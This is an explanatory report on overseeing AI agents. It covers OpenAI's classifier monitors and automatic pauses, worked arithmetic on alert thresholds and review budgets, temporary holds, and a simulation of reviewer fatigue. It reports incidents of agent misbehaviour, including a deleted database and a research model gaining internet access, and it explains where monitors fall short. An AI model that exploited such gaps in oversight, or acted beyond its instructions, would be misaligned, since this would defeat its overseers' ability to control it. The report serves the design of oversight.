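The August changes mainly made detection faster. In the new system, which Maundrill (2026) describes in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, small classifiers read a model's internal activity as it produces each token. If they find something suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's reasoning and actions. The 30 minutes now ran from the suspicious activity rather than from the end of the session. For the database deleted early in a four-hour session, that would cut the longest delay from four hours and 20 minutes to half an hour. According to Constantin, this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed, which is a lot for a system that mainly raises alerts.

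By late October, four automated layers came before any human involvement: the classifiers, an AI reviewer, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that Auto-review was by then mandatory for internal use of Codex and that top-severity alerts immediately paged the security team, but that two coding runs with lower severity ratings did not stop automatically. OpenAI was also working towards a rule to automatically stop any workload without a valid safety case, a documented argument that its monitoring is adequate, but gave no timetable.

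OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a stronger power on 18 November. If one of the company's frontier research models reaches the internet, the monitoring system alerts security staff and pauses the work without waiting for them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that a system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. An agent acting every ten seconds could take three more actions in that time, compared with 180 in half an hour.

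An agent reaching the internet is a good trigger for an automatic pause. OpenAI trains these models without live internet access, so a connection is strong evidence that something has gone wrong, and staff can resume the work if it was a false alarm. It is harder to judge whether an agent has gone beyond its instructions. Auto-review makes that judgement about single requests, but when a monitor finds that an agent has been misbehaving over a whole session, the usual result still appears to be an alert.

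Frontier research models also stop if Control Room becomes unavailable. Stopping is the safer choice because a research model can wait until its monitoring is working again, unlike an aircraft, which has to keep flying when MCAS switches off. However, every outage then interrupts research.

People still make the larger decisions. After monitors detected that a research model had gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. A monitor can be left to pause one job for a few minutes because a mistake would do little harm. Wrongly stopping the company's main research for 11 days would be very disruptive, and there is enough time for people to discuss that decision.

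### Where to spend 200 checks

Seven alerts a day would fit almost any review budget. The monitor in the base-rate example raised about 1,009 alerts a day, of which nine were true, and two reviewers could check only about 200. If they choose at random, they can expect to find:

9 × 200 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 1.8 of the day's 10 harmful events

This is the same as multiplying the 200 checks by 0.9%, the share of alerts that are true. Once alerts outnumber checks, that share determines how much the reviewers find. A more sensitive monitor doesn't help if the extra alerts are mostly false.

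Suppose the organisation sets a stricter threshold, which catches only 60% of harmful events but has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In one day:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.60 = 6
- false alerts: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100
- total: about 106, all of which the reviewers can check

The monitor now misses four harmful events instead of one, but the reviewers find six instead of an average of 1.8. The looser threshold raises 903 alerts that the stricter one doesn't, and three of them are true. If the reviewers use their remaining 94 checks on a random sample of these alerts, they will find another 0.3 harmful events on average.

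| Policy | Alerts checked | Harmful events found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold, random checks | 200 | 1.8 |
| Loose threshold, random checks, twice the staff | 400 | 3.6 |
| Strict threshold | 106 | 6.0 |
| Strict threshold first, then random checks of the rest | 200 | 6.3 |

Reviewing the most suspicious alerts first therefore helps more here than doubling the staff. It requires severity scores that are right more often than not, which an organisation can check by comparing the scores with what reviewers find. The 94 spare checks might also be better used on events that raised no alert. Reviewers would find almost nothing harmful among these on an ordinary day, but over months they would gain some evidence about what the monitor misses.

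The strict threshold works only while reviewers can keep up with the alerts. If the company runs ten times as many agents and harm is equally common, the strict threshold produces about 1,060 alerts a day. The same 200 checks would then find about 11% of harmful events, down from 60%, even though neither the monitor nor the reviewers have become worse. Reid and colleagues list this among the risks of systems with many agents, where oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene. To keep finding 60% without more reviewers, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.014%.

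Layers of automated review are one way to do that. If a second AI model rejects nine out of ten false alerts and keeps all the true ones, the 1,060 alerts become about 160. In practice, the second model would also reject some true alerts.

### Holding the most suspicious cases

Reviewers may find a harmful event only after the damage is done. If they reach one in five in time, then with the strict threshold they would find six events but prevent only 1.2. Finding the other 4.8 would help with repairs and with preventing a repetition.

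A temporary hold gives reviewers time by pausing the agent until a person decides whether it may continue. Pausing every suspicious agent would be disruptive, so suppose the monitor pauses only the 15 most suspicious each day, of which five are about to do harm and 10 are not. (These are the alerts above the stricter threshold in the earlier two-threshold example.) The reviewers check the other 91 alerts as before.

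| | Alerts only | Hold on the top 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks by reviewers | 106 | 106 |
| Harmful events found | 6 | 6 |
| Harmful events prevented | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| Harmless agents paused | 0 | 10 |

The hold prevents four more harmful events a day without any extra checks. At $50,000 per event, that saves $200,000 a day. The hold also wrongly pauses ten harmless agents a day, which costs about $1,000 at $100 per agent per hour if each pause lasts an hour. If reviewers worked only eight hours a day, about two-thirds of these pauses would begin outside working hours and last eight hours on average, raising the daily cost to more than $5,000.

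All this assumes that the monitor pauses the agent before it does any damage. A monitor that reads sessions after they end can't pause anything, and one that takes 30 minutes could pause the agent in time only when the harm develops slowly. The monitor therefore needs to make a fast first judgement, which can be rough because a person will review it.

The review budget also limits the number of holds. Holding all 106 alerts from the strict threshold would still be worthwhile under these assumptions. But if the monitor held all 1,009 from the loose threshold, the reviewers could check only 200 on the first day. More than 800 agents would still be waiting, and the backlog would grow by about that many each day. Employees would soon want to switch the monitor off, as some F-16 units did with Auto GCAS.

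Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what happens if no reviewer responds. An insulin pump resumes delivery by itself because a long interruption would be dangerous. An agent about to delete a database can stay paused overnight, but an agent that answers urgent messages from customers may do harm by stopping. In that case, pausing only the risky action is better than pausing the whole agent.

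Auto-review holds single actions in this way, and an AI reviewer makes the first decision. In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, an agent takes 10,000 actions, and 720 of them go to the reviewer. The reviewer denies seven, and in three cases the agent stops and asks the user. A user who approved actions by hand would have to answer all 720 requests. The user can easily consider three questions carefully, but will never see a dangerous action that the AI reviewer approved.

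### A model of a tiring reviewer

The calculations so far assume that the reviewers' 200th check is as careful as their first. In a simulation without this assumption, independent researcher Turan (2026, *Oversight Has a Capacity*) found that sending more actions to a person makes a system safer up to a point and less safe beyond it.

The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, from routine file edits to attempts to leak secrets. Turan chose mostly difficult cases and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depends on how many actions the reviewer has already handled:

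r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − K))

Here ℓ is the number of actions reviewed so far and K is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to 60% at 45 reviews and 20% at 65, where it stays.

A dangerous action can get through in two ways. With a high threshold, the system lets it run without asking. With a low one, it reaches a reviewer who has already worked through many other actions. Turan tried different thresholds and found the share of actions to escalate, meaning to send to the reviewer, that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

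| Reviewer's capacity (K) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse than the best setting at all three capacities. Without fatigue, the best policy for the same data had been to escalate almost everything. For that result, Turan assumed a perfect reviewer and treated allowing an action that should be blocked as 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

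The result comes from a simulation that assumes reviewers tire. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study that measures fatigue in real reviewers. Because the simulation's formula makes reviewers worse with every extra review, it is not surprising that too many reviews do harm. The paper shows how such fatigue would change the best policy, but it provides no evidence that real reviewers tire at this rate or in this pattern.

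Real reviewers may not start out perfect either. The testers in Anthropic's study missed most of the planted commands even early in a session, so limiting the number of checks would not have made their reviews reliable. An organisation with similar reviewers would gain more from making each check easier than from finding the ideal number of checks.

The percentages in the table also depend on the unusual mix of actions. Two-thirds of the 125 were dangerous, so nearly every escalation was worth making. Even the reviewer with a capacity of 10 did best when sent about 80 actions, because an exhausted reviewer still caught a fifth of the dangerous ones. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, most escalations would use up the reviewer's attention on harmless actions, so the safest share to escalate would probably be far below 64%.

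The order of reviews also matters. Excess escalation does harm because the reviewer tires on harmless actions before reaching dangerous ones. If the reviewer could start with the riskiest actions, adding less suspicious ones at the end would not reduce the attention given to the first. Even a tired reviewer would catch some of the added dangers, so in Turan's model, escalating everything would never be worse than escalating less. A person who approves an agent's actions one by one has to take them as they come, but a team that reviews finished sessions can sort them by risk. Too many requests are therefore a greater danger at a permission prompt than in a queue like the one OpenAI described in March.

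Suppose the two reviewers, who can carefully check 200 alerts a day between them, instead skim all 1,009, spending under a minute on each. Under Turan's formula, they would find about 3.4 of the day's harmful events. That is more than the 1.8 they would find by carefully checking 200 alerts at random, because the formula sets a minimum catch rate of 20%. It is still well below the six they would find with the strict threshold.

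Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the roles of a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict follower of rules. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but if they differ this much, the number of true alerts a team finds will depend partly on who is on duty.

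Control protocols are oversight schemes that assume a fixed number of reliable human audits. Researchers who design them should measure how reliable those audits remain at the planned workload before relying on them.
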